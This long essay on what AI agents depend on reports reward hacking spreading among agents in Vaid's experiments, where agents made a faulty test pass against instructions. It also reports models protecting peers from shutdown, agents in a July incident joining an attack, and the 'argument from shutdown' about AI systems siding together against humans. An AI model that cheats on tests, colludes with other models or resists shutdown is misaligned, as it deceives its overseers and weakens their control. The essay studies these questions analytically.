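Experiments can separate some of the causes that were mixed together in the July incident. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests, but one test was faulty and failed every correct program. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at a particular test and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

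When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read what the others had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights and the rule were the same throughout. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. Agents seem to have taken a teammate's cheat partly as permission and partly as an example of how to pass.

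To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and each of the rest could see the code of six neighbours. Nothing was labelled this time. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of that gap may come from timing, because agents in later rounds had more cheating neighbours and had also been failing for longer. The experiments with teams are better evidence that contact itself matters, because they changed one thing at a time.

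These results make it more plausible that the message board changed the agents that found it, as well as attracting agents already inclined to cheat. They don't show an alliance, because Vaid's agents gained nothing by helping one another and also became more honest when their neighbours were. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest teammate and to 2 after two warnings. Warnings had much less effect once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

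The effect also depended heavily on the model. Most of the experiments, including the networks, used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Every other OpenAI model that Vaid tried cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did two small open-weight models, one of them Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Models in the same situation behaved very differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that position alone decides what AI systems do. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so this result doesn't show that Claude models are reliably honest.

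A group of agents can also split over whether to cheat. Google DeepMind had a swarm of 100 agents work on mathematical proofs. A flaw in the grading program let false proofs through, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reports that about 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, for example by auditing the fakes and warning their peers. They could not stop the cheating because they had no means of enforcement. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, hardly considered telling anyone outside the message board.

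For task agents, whether a habit survives the end of a run matters as much as how it spreads. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the habit was therefore lost when a new instance took over, even though it had the notes. The habit could still reach later models if developers trained them on records of successful cheating, which is roughly what OpenAI found in its own training runs.

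### Short-lived copies in earlier theory

Economists and philosophers wrote about temporary copies before any AI system worked this way. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by ems, software emulations of human brains that anyone with the hardware can copy. An em may make a copy of itself, called a spur, to work for a few hours and then end or retire. Hanson expects many ems to accept this calmly because other copies with almost all the same memories carry on. A spur's end may therefore seem to it more like forgetting an afternoon than like dying.

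Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the idea to intelligent software in general and compared the result to social insects. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala, in a summary on the forum LessWrong, attribute the advantage mainly to copying, since a group can duplicate and preserve whichever members have useful traits.

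The July agents look a little like spurs or ants. One passed its work to a duplicate, and others gave up their runs for the message board. But a spur has an original that lives on and may benefit from the work, while an evaluation doesn't change the weights behind a task agent. The comparison with ants also fits poorly because, although some agents quickly took up risky experiments, others hesitated and came under pressure from their peers.

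Shulman's theory also needs some process that makes self-sacrificing groups more common. The internal model came from OpenAI's training, not from a competition between groups of copies. When training rewarded collaboration, it made later instances more collaborative. That is a kind of selection, but OpenAI decides what to reward and can stop at any time.

### The fate of the internal model

By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving the internal model's family and locked down the weights, except for one little-used version that it missed, then found and shut down on 29 July. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model and the models derived from it. It then moved the family's weights into restricted storage, removed the available copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could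 no longer use the model.

By 26 August, OpenAI had neither said it would delete the weights nor promised to keep them, so the model was in a worse position than a retired Claude model. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, stayed in public use.

If the internal model had goals that it could pursue only while running, the attack set them back far more than a failed evaluation would have. An agent that volunteered for a dangerous experiment gave up the rest of one run, while the attack prevented every later run that the model and its derivative models might have had. The agent that refused to take part was very probably also an instance of the internal model, and its refusal did not change what happened to the weights.

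## OpenClaw: a personal agent kept by one owner

OpenClaw, a free program for running personal agents, spread quickly in early 2026. Its developers first called it Clawdbot but renamed it at the request of Anthropic, which found the name too close to Claude.

The program and the agent's notes are on the owner's machine, but the model the agent uses usually belongs to a company that charges for each use. So an OpenClaw agent depends on its owner to keep its notes and pay for the model, and usually on a company to provide the model.

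### How the agent works

The program connects a model to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. When the owner sends a message, the program builds a prompt from the agent's files, descriptions of its tools and the recent conversation, and sends it to the model. If the model's reply calls for an action, such as checking a calendar, the program carries it out. A timer called a heartbeat also wakes the agent at intervals, so it can look at email or do maintenance when nobody has written to it.

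The agent's character and memory are stored as plain text. According to NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, SOUL.md defines the agent's persona and tone, USER.md describes the owner, and MEMORY.md holds long-term memories distilled from daily notes. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent itself reviews the daily notes, adds the important parts to its long-term memory, and can edit any of these files.

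OpenClaw supplies the agent with a default SOUL.md, which includes the lines "Each session, you wake up fresh. These files *are* your memory." The agent may revise the file as it learns who it is, but should tell the owner of any change, because "it's your soul, and they should know".

### What can end or change it

An owner can delete an agent's files in seconds. OpenClaw's *agent workspace* recommends keeping a private backup, but the owner has to set up the copy on another machine and separately copy the transcripts of past sessions, which are in a different folder. An agent can also lose its memory without anyone deleting it. OpenClaw's *Where things live on disk* advises owners whose agent "forgets" after a restart to check that the program is still using the same folder.

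Neglect is probably more common than deletion. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, went offline for about 44 hours after a security breach. When it restarted on 3 February, every agent needed its owner to log it in again. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 75.4% of the agents that had seemed to run most independently never reappeared during the rest of the 14-day study. Some may have carried on working for their owners elsewhere, so this suggests that owners lost interest in Moltbook but doesn't prove that they deleted anything.

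The company behind the model can stop an agent without touching its files. An agent set to use the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI kept updating would have stopped working on 17 February 2026, when the company ended developers' access to it. One set to Claude Fable 5 would have stopped on the evening of 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew that model to comply with the US government's directive. In both cases the owner could have kept the agent's files and chosen another model.

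Owners also change models by choice. Brandie, the teacher, moved her companion Daniel from GPT-4o to Claude in February, doing by hand roughly what OpenClaw lets an owner do in its settings. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people with agents on Moltbook and found that 50 had changed their agent's setup. For 14 of the 50, the most recent change was to the model settings, tools or information sources, and for another 14 it was to stored context or memory. The survey groups new models with new tools, but it suggests that owners treat an agent's memory as something to adjust.

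A few lines of text can determine whether an agent remembers past sessions and whether it acts independently. In an experiment described in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers used one configuration file to tell an agent to ignore its usual memory instructions, write nothing down and treat every session as completely fresh. They used another to give an agent "FULL autonomy" to post without waiting for human input, and left its memory on.

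Moltbook had some of this power too. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents downloaded instructions from the site at every heartbeat, including a directive to "upvote generously". Whoever ran the site could therefore change the instructions of every agent that used it, whatever the agent's owner had written.

### What it costs to keep one

Dube and colleagues found that each call one OpenClaw agent, Corvus, made to its model included about 25,300 tokens of fixed material before Corvus read any posts. Heartbeats came every 30 minutes to four hours. If each heartbeat needs only one call, this material adds up to about 152,000 tokens a day at the four-hour interval and about 1.2 million at the 30-minute interval.

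The table turns this into a monthly bill at two illustrative prices, since prices differ greatly between models. The cheaper closed model costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and the more expensive one costs five times as much. Each reply is 300 tokens long. For comparison, the owner could buy an $1,800 computer that lasts three years and runs a mid-sized open-weight model, such as a Qwen model. The computer draws 50 watts when idle and another 350 during each 20-second call, and electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour.

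| Use | Calls a day | Tokens read a month | Cheaper closed model | Dearer closed model | Own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heartbeat every four hours | 6 | 4.6 million | $5 | $24 | $57 |
| A heartbeat every 30 minutes | 48 | 36 million | $39 | $193 | $57 |
| The same, plus 100 calls of work for the owner | 148 | 112 million | $119 | $595 | $58 |

Discounts for repeated text could lower the closed models' bills considerably, because most of the prompt stays the same between calls. The more expensive model would also probably do better work than anything that runs on an $1,800 computer. But how the costs grow with use matters more than the exact figures. With a rented model, an owner has a financial reason to wake the agent less often. With a home computer, the machine accounts for about $50 of the monthly cost, and running the agent 25 times as often adds only about a dollar.

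A local model also frees the agent from the model company's decisions, since the company can't retire a file on the owner's disk. But the agent then depends more on the owner, who now supplies the model as well as the memory and the money.

### What agents wrote about memory and owners

Agents on Moltbook often wrote about their own existence. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 122,438 posts from roughly the site's first week and sorted the titles of 106,136 of them by topic. Consciousness and identity was the largest theme, with 30.87% of the posts. One agent described waking each morning with no memories and checking "my own diary to find out who I am".

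Dube and colleagues studied a longer period, from 27 January to 18 February, with 361,605 posts from 47,379 agents. They classed 21.3% of posts on substantive topics as being about the agents themselves. The two shares differ partly because the studies used different categories, but both are large. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) found that even discussions of science included a cluster of 2,752 posts and replies about whether agents' identity and memory persist.

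Li and colleagues took some of this as a sign of a survival instinct. They quote an agent that had built a system to preserve its tasks when its working memory overflowed, and another that wanted to be the first "to pay my own server bills". An agent that paid its own bills would depend less on its owner's continued interest, but it would still need a company to accept its money and someone to keep the computer powered.

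Dube and colleagues have a simpler explanation, that the agents were elaborating on their files. The default SOUL.md states that the model wakes up fresh each session and survives through its notes, and a model trained on human writing about death and memory loss can easily expand on that. One agent wrote that its memory "dies every session unless I beg the filesystem to remember". Of about 210 posts that a classifier had labelled as fearful, 19.5% expressed existential anxiety and only 6.2% involved a concrete technical risk. The researchers inferred the cause from the software and didn't rewrite the file to see whether the anxiety went away. Still, the posts match the file's wording so closely that they are poor evidence of what agents would want without it.

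When agents passed judgement on humans in general, they were usually negative. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, searched 1,084,831 posts from 103,408 agents for sweeping claims about humans and found 5,248 that judged them. Of these, 68.5% concerned competence and about 73% were negative. Some agents described human oversight as slow, inattentive or a leash, and a few posts imagined replacing humans. The candidate sentences that the researchers examined came from only 14,729 posts, or 1.4% of the total, so such claims were a small part of what agents wrote.

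Agents tended to describe their own owners differently. Lai and colleagues asked the owners they interviewed to pass four questions to their agents, and six agents answered. One wrote of its owner that "the shape is his, but the voice is mine", and added that it couldn't reproduce that voice without him. Another called its owner an "architectural collaborator". Six agents whose owners volunteered for interviews can't represent all the others, but their answers show that a low opinion of "humans" on Moltbook didn't rule out a warm description of an owner.

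### How much of it humans wrote

Humans could shape a post by typing it themselves, by telling an agent what to post, or by writing the files the agent worked from. The breach exposed how easily they could type posts themselves. Li reports that anyone could post as any agent, and that roughly 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, about 88 each.

Li tried to detect human prompting from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while a person gives instructions at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed agents with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

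These figures probably understate how many agents posted on their own. If an agent posts at each heartbeat with a constant probability *p*, its score is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half its heartbeats therefore scores 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even though nobody prompted it. The site's outage could also inflate scores. An agent that posted every four hours for a week, apart from one 48-hour silence, would score about 1.3 if that silence counted. Li's other signs of human involvement, such as promotional language, didn't match the timing either.

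Li traced six viral phenomena, including claims of consciousness, a religion and manifestos against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, the site's design encouraged a fifth, and the sixth was mixed.

Owners strongly influence even the posts that no human prompted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that owners' files set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a programmable persona. Lai and colleagues note that Moltbook doesn't record whether owners drafted or edited posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which found that one account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, did not verify that every account belonged to a machine. Moltbook is therefore weak evidence that AI systems, left to themselves, would develop a common grievance against humans.

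### Closer to one person than to other agents

Whether an agent should side with other agents or with its owner depends on what it counts as its own interest. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an AI system should see its identity as a pattern of information that others can carry to some degree. It should then care about each carrier's wellbeing in proportion to how much of the pattern that carrier holds:

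*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of person or system *i*, which could mean pleasure or the achievement of goals, and *c*(*i*) is its connectedness to the pattern. Hendrycks calculates *c*(*i*) by dividing the credit for each piece of the pattern equally among everyone who carries it, adding up *i*'s shares, and dividing the total by the size of the whole pattern. Each carrier therefore gets very little credit for common knowledge but a lot for a history that only two parties share.

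An agent's pattern might have 100 units of information, 90 from its model and 10 from its history with its owner. A million running instances, including this one, share the 90 units, while only the agent and its owner carry the other 10. The owner's connectedness is (10 ÷ 2) ÷ 100, or 5%. Any other instance of the model has a connectedness of (90 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ 100, or 0.00009%. By this measure, the agent has about 55,000 times as much reason to care about its owner as about any one other instance.

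This reply to the argument from shutdown is weaker than it looks, because the other instances together carry almost 90% of the pattern. If an alliance of AI systems would benefit each of them equally and harm the owner by a similar amount, the formula favours the alliance by about 18 to 1. Hendrycks would answer that a stable system of values filters out generic traits, because they don't distinguish one individual from another. That leaves only the ten units of private history, of which the owner carries half and the other instances none.

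So the result depends heavily on whether the model's general abilities count as part of the agent. When an owner changes the underlying model, the agent loses almost nothing if only its private history counts, but most of itself if everything counts.

On Moltbook, at least, agents built up little private history with one another. Dube and colleagues found that 94.7% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that OpenClaw didn't automatically save what an agent read there. Li found that an agent almost never returned another's comment. Still, 34 of the 50 owners who answered Lai and colleagues' question about influence said that other agents' reactions had affected their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. Software that saved agents' exchanges might create stronger ties between them.

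Hendrycks wants developers to deliberately build ties between AI systems and people, which he calls identity engineering. He regards one system with a thin relationship to hundreds of millions of users as dangerous, because it would lose nothing of itself by harming any of them. GPT-4o had this kind of relationship with its users, however attached they were to it. Hendrycks expects agents with deep private histories to resist any general attack on humanity, because each would have a person to protect. He also wants those histories kept private. If a company trained its next model on them, every instance would carry them and the owner's share would shrink.

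This plan is vulnerable because anyone who can edit the files can design the tie between agent and owner. An owner could write ten years of friendship into MEMORY.md in an afternoon, and the agent would read it as its past. Under Hendrycks's formula, an invented history creates no real connection because the owner doesn't carry it either, but an agent that has only its files can't easily check. One agent in the study by Lai and colleagues wrote that it could not post replies without its owner's approval, and that this approval "makes my agency possible". The owner said there was no such step, and the agent had been posting automatically every three hours.

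A sincere account of a relationship can therefore be wrong about basic facts, and a company that wanted loyal customers could write statements of devotion into its agents' files. Real ties are risky too, because an agent bound to one person has a reason to protect that person, even if they are a fraudster, and gains no particular reason to care about the people they harm.

The owner's interests and the agent's would also sometimes differ. Owners who run dozens of agents may hardly notice the loss of one. An owner might also want a cheaper model, a new persona or time away from the agent, and any of these could end an agent whose goal was to keep helping that person. Such an agent would be safest with an owner who was healthy, able to afford it and fond of it, and who kept backups.

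## Moxie and Waymo: robots that need bodies, servers and permission

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can move it to another computer by copying a few folders. Nobody can copy the body of a robot or other embodied system that way, and these systems often depend on their makers' software too. Moxie, a talking robot for children, and Waymo's driverless cars both depend on bodies, software and people, but they are vulnerable at different points.

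### What ran where in Moxie

Embodied, an American company, sold Moxie for $799 to families with children aged 5 to 10. The robot led a child through "missions" so that the two could get to know each other. It could also tell jokes, play games and chat about the child's interests and emotions. According to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters*, all of these abilities required a constant internet connection to an AI system in the cloud. The family owned the robot's body, but Embodied controlled the servers these abilities depended on.

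In December 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing. According to its *Closing FAQs*, the main investor in a vital funding round had withdrawn at the last minute and the company couldn't find another in time. Embodied warned that the robots would probably stop working "within days". It offered no refunds or repairs, and told customers who had bought a Moxie on credit to contact their lenders about the remaining payments. Its terms of service allowed it to end the service at any time without notice. It gave parents a letter to help them explain the news to their children.

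The Moxie robots faced shutdown because their funding was about to end, not because anyone had decided that Moxie was dangerous or that a newer model should have its servers. If Moxie had the goal of keeping a child company, it needed more human involvement, especially money from an investor, whereas the argument from shutdown treats human control as the threat.

Families' affection for Moxie didn't provide the money to keep it running. Popular Science's *‘I love you… goodbye’* reports that some parents proposed paying much higher subscription fees and that others allegedly suggested buying the company. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri*, a guest essay by a robotics researcher, discusses three earlier home robot companies that failed within about a year of one another, although Anki had reportedly raised more than $180 million and sold its robots for about $250. The essay argues that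 a physical robot creates a stronger emotional bond than a disembodied voice, but that none of these companies turned that bond into a lasting product. A family may pay for a robot once and stay attached to it for years, while the company has to pay for servers every month.

### Running Moxie without its maker

Embodied had told owners that nobody could reproduce the cloud services locally, but it soon released OpenMoxie, a program that turns an owner's computer into a server for the robot. Techdirt's *Embodied Is Actually Trying To Release ‘Moxie’ Robots* quotes the company's plan to maintain the robot's "basic functionality" and let technically inclined owners add features or change its abilities.

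An owner first had to connect the robot to Wi-Fi and let it download a final update, version 24.10.803, which could take an hour. The owner then installed OpenMoxie and set up the robot to use it. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* warned that the company's servers would close by 30 January. After that, a Moxie without the update would have no working service and no official way to get the update.

Whether a Moxie kept working could therefore depend on whether somebody had switched it on in time to get the update. On an owners' forum, someone asked in *Setting Up OpenMoxie for Your Moxie Robot* whether OpenMoxie would work with a robot that had never been used. Another member doubted it, because that robot wouldn't have the update. Second-hand robots with the right software version can still run, according to *Tips for purchasing a Moxie robot from the M3GAN 2.0 movie*, on the same forum. Six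 Degrees of Robotics' *What Happens When Robots Die?* suggests that many owners may have missed the update or found the setup too hard, but gives no numbers.

OpenMoxie lets a Moxie robot keep working if Embodied's servers fail, but it makes the robot more dependent on its owner, who must keep a server running without customer support. The robot still needs a language model to hold a conversation, so the owner has to run an open-weight model at home or pay another company to use a closed one. The owner can also modify the robot in ways that only Embodied could before.

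Some losses may be permanent. Embodied said it would delete all the personal data it held when it dissolved, so a revived Moxie might have much less information about its child. If the robot's goal were to help that child, losing this data could matter more than changing servers. Embodied no longer makes Moxie's body, so the number of working robots will shrink as motors and batteries wear out, even though people can download OpenMoxie as often as they like.

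### More humanoids, and makers that fail

Moxie's problem has persisted as the industry has grown. At least 29 Chinese robotics companies have gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years*. Infore Robotics, which made industrial robots, was valued at $500 million ten months after its founding, but it never sold its products on a large scale and entered bankruptcy liquidation in July 2026. Smorobot sold its pool-cleaning robots, but customers paid late. Dataa Robotics, which called itself the world's first operator of cloud-based robots, couldn't find a lasting market and ran short of cash.

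Dataa is the closest of these to Embodied, since its business also relied on the cloud. The count of 29 is less informative about how many robots stopped working, because a company may fail before it sells many machines, and some industrial robots can run for years after their maker closes.

The research company IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. China accounted for over 19,000 of them, or 77.9%, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026).

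ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists different counts: 19,100 robots worldwide, more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000. The alliance has an interest in a high number, and the counters may also define "humanoid" differently.

Most of these humanoids don't do work that a factory or household relies on. IDC found that research and education, performances and displays, and government data-collection centres took 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% in 2025. Counterpoint, another research company, put a similar group of uses at over 60%. In its figures, guiding visitors and helping shoppers accounted for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and logistics for 5% (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*). The robots in the data-collection centres are used to gather training data for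 later systems.

AgiBot and Unitree made about three-quarters of the robots in Counterpoint's count. Unitree is profitable and listed in Shanghai, so the typical new humanoid probably has a more financially secure maker than Moxie did. But if either company failed, far more robots would lose their maker at once than in most of the 29 closures.

Families may soon take the same risk they took with Moxie. IDC reports that manufacturers have begun selling small, cheap humanoids online for children's education and companionship. Buyers would do well to ask which functions still work if the maker shuts down its servers.

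### What a driverless car needs

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs one driving system, the Waymo Driver, in thousands of cars. Each car has the driving software on board, whereas Moxie's abilities depended on remote servers. Families owned their Moxies, but Waymo owns its cars, so passengers have no say over updates and no car to keep if the company fails.

Waymo's electric cars carry their own software, but they still need people to charge and maintain them. Waymo hired Avis, the car rental company, to charge, refuel and clean its cars in Phoenix, change their brakes and rotate their tyres, while Waymo looked after the sensors (Waymo, 2017). It still divides the work in a similar way. The trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech reports that each new city requires depots, charging equipment and teams of technicians. Avis provides these in Dallas, and the Spanish company Avomo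 provides them in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo has also advertised for a technician to work with the vehicle manufacturers on difficult faults, at its own depots and its partners'.

Much of the work is simple manual labor. Moove's *Fleet Deployment Specialist*, a job advertisement for work with autonomous cars in Scottsdale, Arizona, lists duties that include plugging in chargers, moving vehicles and removing biohazards from the interiors.

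The cars also rely on human advice. When the driving system can't resolve a situation, it can send a question to Waymo's Remote Assistance team. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February, when the company had 3,000 cars, or roughly one worker for every 43 cars. Their exchanges with a car usually last seconds, and the system may reject their advice. Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing that some of them work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

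Other companies give remote workers more power than Waymo does. In a letter that Senator Ed Markey's office (2026) published, Tesla says its operators can reboot a car's system, change its path and, as a last resort, drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo says it uses no remote drivers. If both driving systems had goals, Tesla's system would be under much closer human control, but a stranded Tesla might get moving sooner.

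Finally, the cars need permission. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing driverless cars and for deploying them with the public. A car that is ready to drive can still be barred from a particular road.

### California closes its freeways

Waymo had trouble with freeway construction long before California acted. On 19 April 2026, five of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, a week after another Waymo had done the same. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped freeway driving and recalled the software in 3,871 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates that 100% of those vehicles have the defect.

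In a recall, owners normally bring their cars to a dealer. Waymo owned every affected car, so it sent out new software itself. The update began on 16 June and reached every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. Freeway rides resumed from 25 June. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more priority. As part of the fix, Waymo also arranged for its remote workers to help more when a car entered a construction zone.

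On 5 November, three Waymo cars still entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permits on 11 November, calling its driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the restriction covered both deployment and driverless testing.

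The order became public on 17 November. By then, Waymo had stopped freeway rides in all five areas that offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. California had no power over the last three. Waymo probably paused rides there too because its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco run much the same software, so a fault in one is likely to exist in the other. It was the company's second freeway pause of the year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Rides on city streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained people behind the wheel.

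On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each of which appears to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it kept the cars off freeways as a temporary remedy. The other recall concerned police directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision after something briefly blocked a car's view of an officer. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, nearly two weeks before it filed the recall.

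Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The DMV still took away their access to freeways because of a particular danger to construction workers that Waymo had already tried and failed to fix. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has effectively corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. If the driving system had the goal of carrying passengers on freeways, it would need to satisfy the DMV, and Waymo's engineers would be best placed to help it do so.

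### One body or the whole fleet

The loss of one body has very different effects from the loss of the software that all the bodies use.

| Loss | Moxie | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| One body | One family loses its robot, and the others keep working | The fleet shrinks by about 0.02% |
| Shared software or servers | Every robot stops until its owner sets up a local server | Every car stops carrying passengers unless a human drives |
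| The company | Owners get no repairs or new bodies, but may keep their robots running | The cars have nobody to charge, update or insure them unless a buyer steps in |

Losing one car would be a very small setback for Waymo's driving system, since thousands of others run the same software. A broken body could be serious for a Moxie whose goal concerned one child, though less so while Embodied could still supply another and connect it to the same account.

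As with copies of Qwen, large numbers offer little protection against one event that affects them all. A breakdown in one of Waymo's 4,488 cars leaves the others running, but one bad update or one order from a regulator could stop a large share of them together. Being able to update many cars at once also makes repairs fast. Before the freeway recalls, Waymo dealt with a fault involving flooded roads by sending new maps and weather limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles, according to NHTSA.

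Sending an update to every car is easier than making sure the update fixes the problem. In November the regulator began examining whether an update from late 2025 had failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses that had their red lights flashing. Most of the violations happened after Waymo had said the fix was in place.

### What nobody can copy

Someone who has a model's weights can copy them in minutes and run them on existing hardware, but a second robot needs its own motors, sensors and batteries. IDC valued humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 at more than $740 million, or about $30,000 per robot. Each robot also takes up electricity, depot space and technicians' time that no other robot can use at that moment.

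Bodies also wear out. If a fleet has *N* machines that last *L* years on average, its owner must add *N*/*L* a year to keep it the same size. If Waymo cars lasted five years on average, a fleet of 4,488 would need about 900 new cars a year, as well as replacement tyres and brakes for the cars in service.

A robot needs parts that fit, while even a large AI model can move between many similar machines. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing* (2025) describes the company's final delivery of cars from Jaguar early that year. Waymo planned to fit its equipment to more than 2,000 of them and then put a newer version of its system into a different vehicle, the Zeekr RT. The driving system could outlast the supply of Jaguars only because Waymo's engineers adapted it to another vehicle. A small Qwen model, by contrast, could run on an ordinary laptop for years without anyone making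 new parts for it.

Extra copies of a model's weights make their loss less likely, but each extra part a factory needs makes a stoppage more likely, because the lack of one part can halt production. Suppose that building and maintaining a robot takes 50 different inputs, such as copper, tyres and camera lenses, and that machines have a 95% chance of being able to supply each one without people. If those chances are independent, the probability that machines can supply all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Even at 99% per input, it is about 61%.

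Robots that learned to mine copper would probably be good at related jobs too, so the real chances wouldn't be independent. That makes robots more likely to manage entirely without people than the calculation suggests. Stockpiles would also let them run for a while with some inputs missing. Still, robots that can do almost everything may continue to depend on people for the rest.

### Robots that build robots

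Robots and automation are taking over some of this work. Waymo says its factory in Mesa, Arizona, which it runs with the car-parts company Magna, will add an automated assembly line and could eventually produce tens of thousands of cars a year. Finished cars assigned to Phoenix drive themselves out of the factory and can pick up a passenger within 30 minutes. Waymo had just over 1,500 cars in May 2025 and almost three times as many by November 2026. Alvarez (2026) reports in *953 Waymo Ojai robotaxis counted at Arizona factory, 684 ready to deploy* that outside observers counted 953 newer vehicles in August. If the cars do last five years, those vehicles would cover about a year of replacements.

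Humanoid robots have started making parts that other robots could use. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot's G2 robots work on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and a heavy-duty robot from Galbot passed its acceptance test on a line at the battery maker CATL in March 2026. IDC has raised its forecast for annual humanoid shipments in 2030 by about half, to more than 750,000. If a large share of those go to factories, robots could do much of the work of assembling later robots within a few years.

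Beyond assembly, people still mine the materials, design the parts, run most of the factories and decide who gets the finished machines. Repair may be harder to automate than assembly, because each worn or damaged car needs slightly different work, while a production line repeats the same task. Waymo's cars can drive themselves to a depot, but people there still plug them in and clean up after passengers.

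These developments would also change the prospects of AI systems without bodies. If a model in a data centre had the goal of running without people, it would need machines to replace failed chips and maintain the power supply, so it would have good reason to favour capable robots. The robots might need the model to plan their work. This mutual need would be a more convincing basis for an alliance than the fact that humans can switch both of them off. For now, human technicians are far better than humanoids at this maintenance, so the model would do better to depend on the technicians.

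## Experiments on whether models protect one another

Real models may not do what would serve them if they had goals. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2026) tested whether models protect one another. They gave models office tasks that a model could complete faithfully only by causing another model's shutdown. They call it peer-preservation when a model acts on its own initiative to protect another. All eight models they tested did this at least some of the time, which looks like good evidence for step 4 of the argument from shutdown, that AI systems would side together against humans.

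### Tasks that would shut down a peer

The experiments took place in an invented company called OpenBrain. Each model had a "peer", another AI agent it had supposedly worked with before. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a later replication on the forum LessWrong, describes six scenarios:

- In one, the model grades a year of financial results so bad that an accurate grade would trigger the peer's shutdown.
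- In three, it scores 20 of the peer's answers, which the researchers chose so that the peer would fail. One of these also gives the model access to the setting that controls shutdowns, and another compares its behaviour with and without monitoring.
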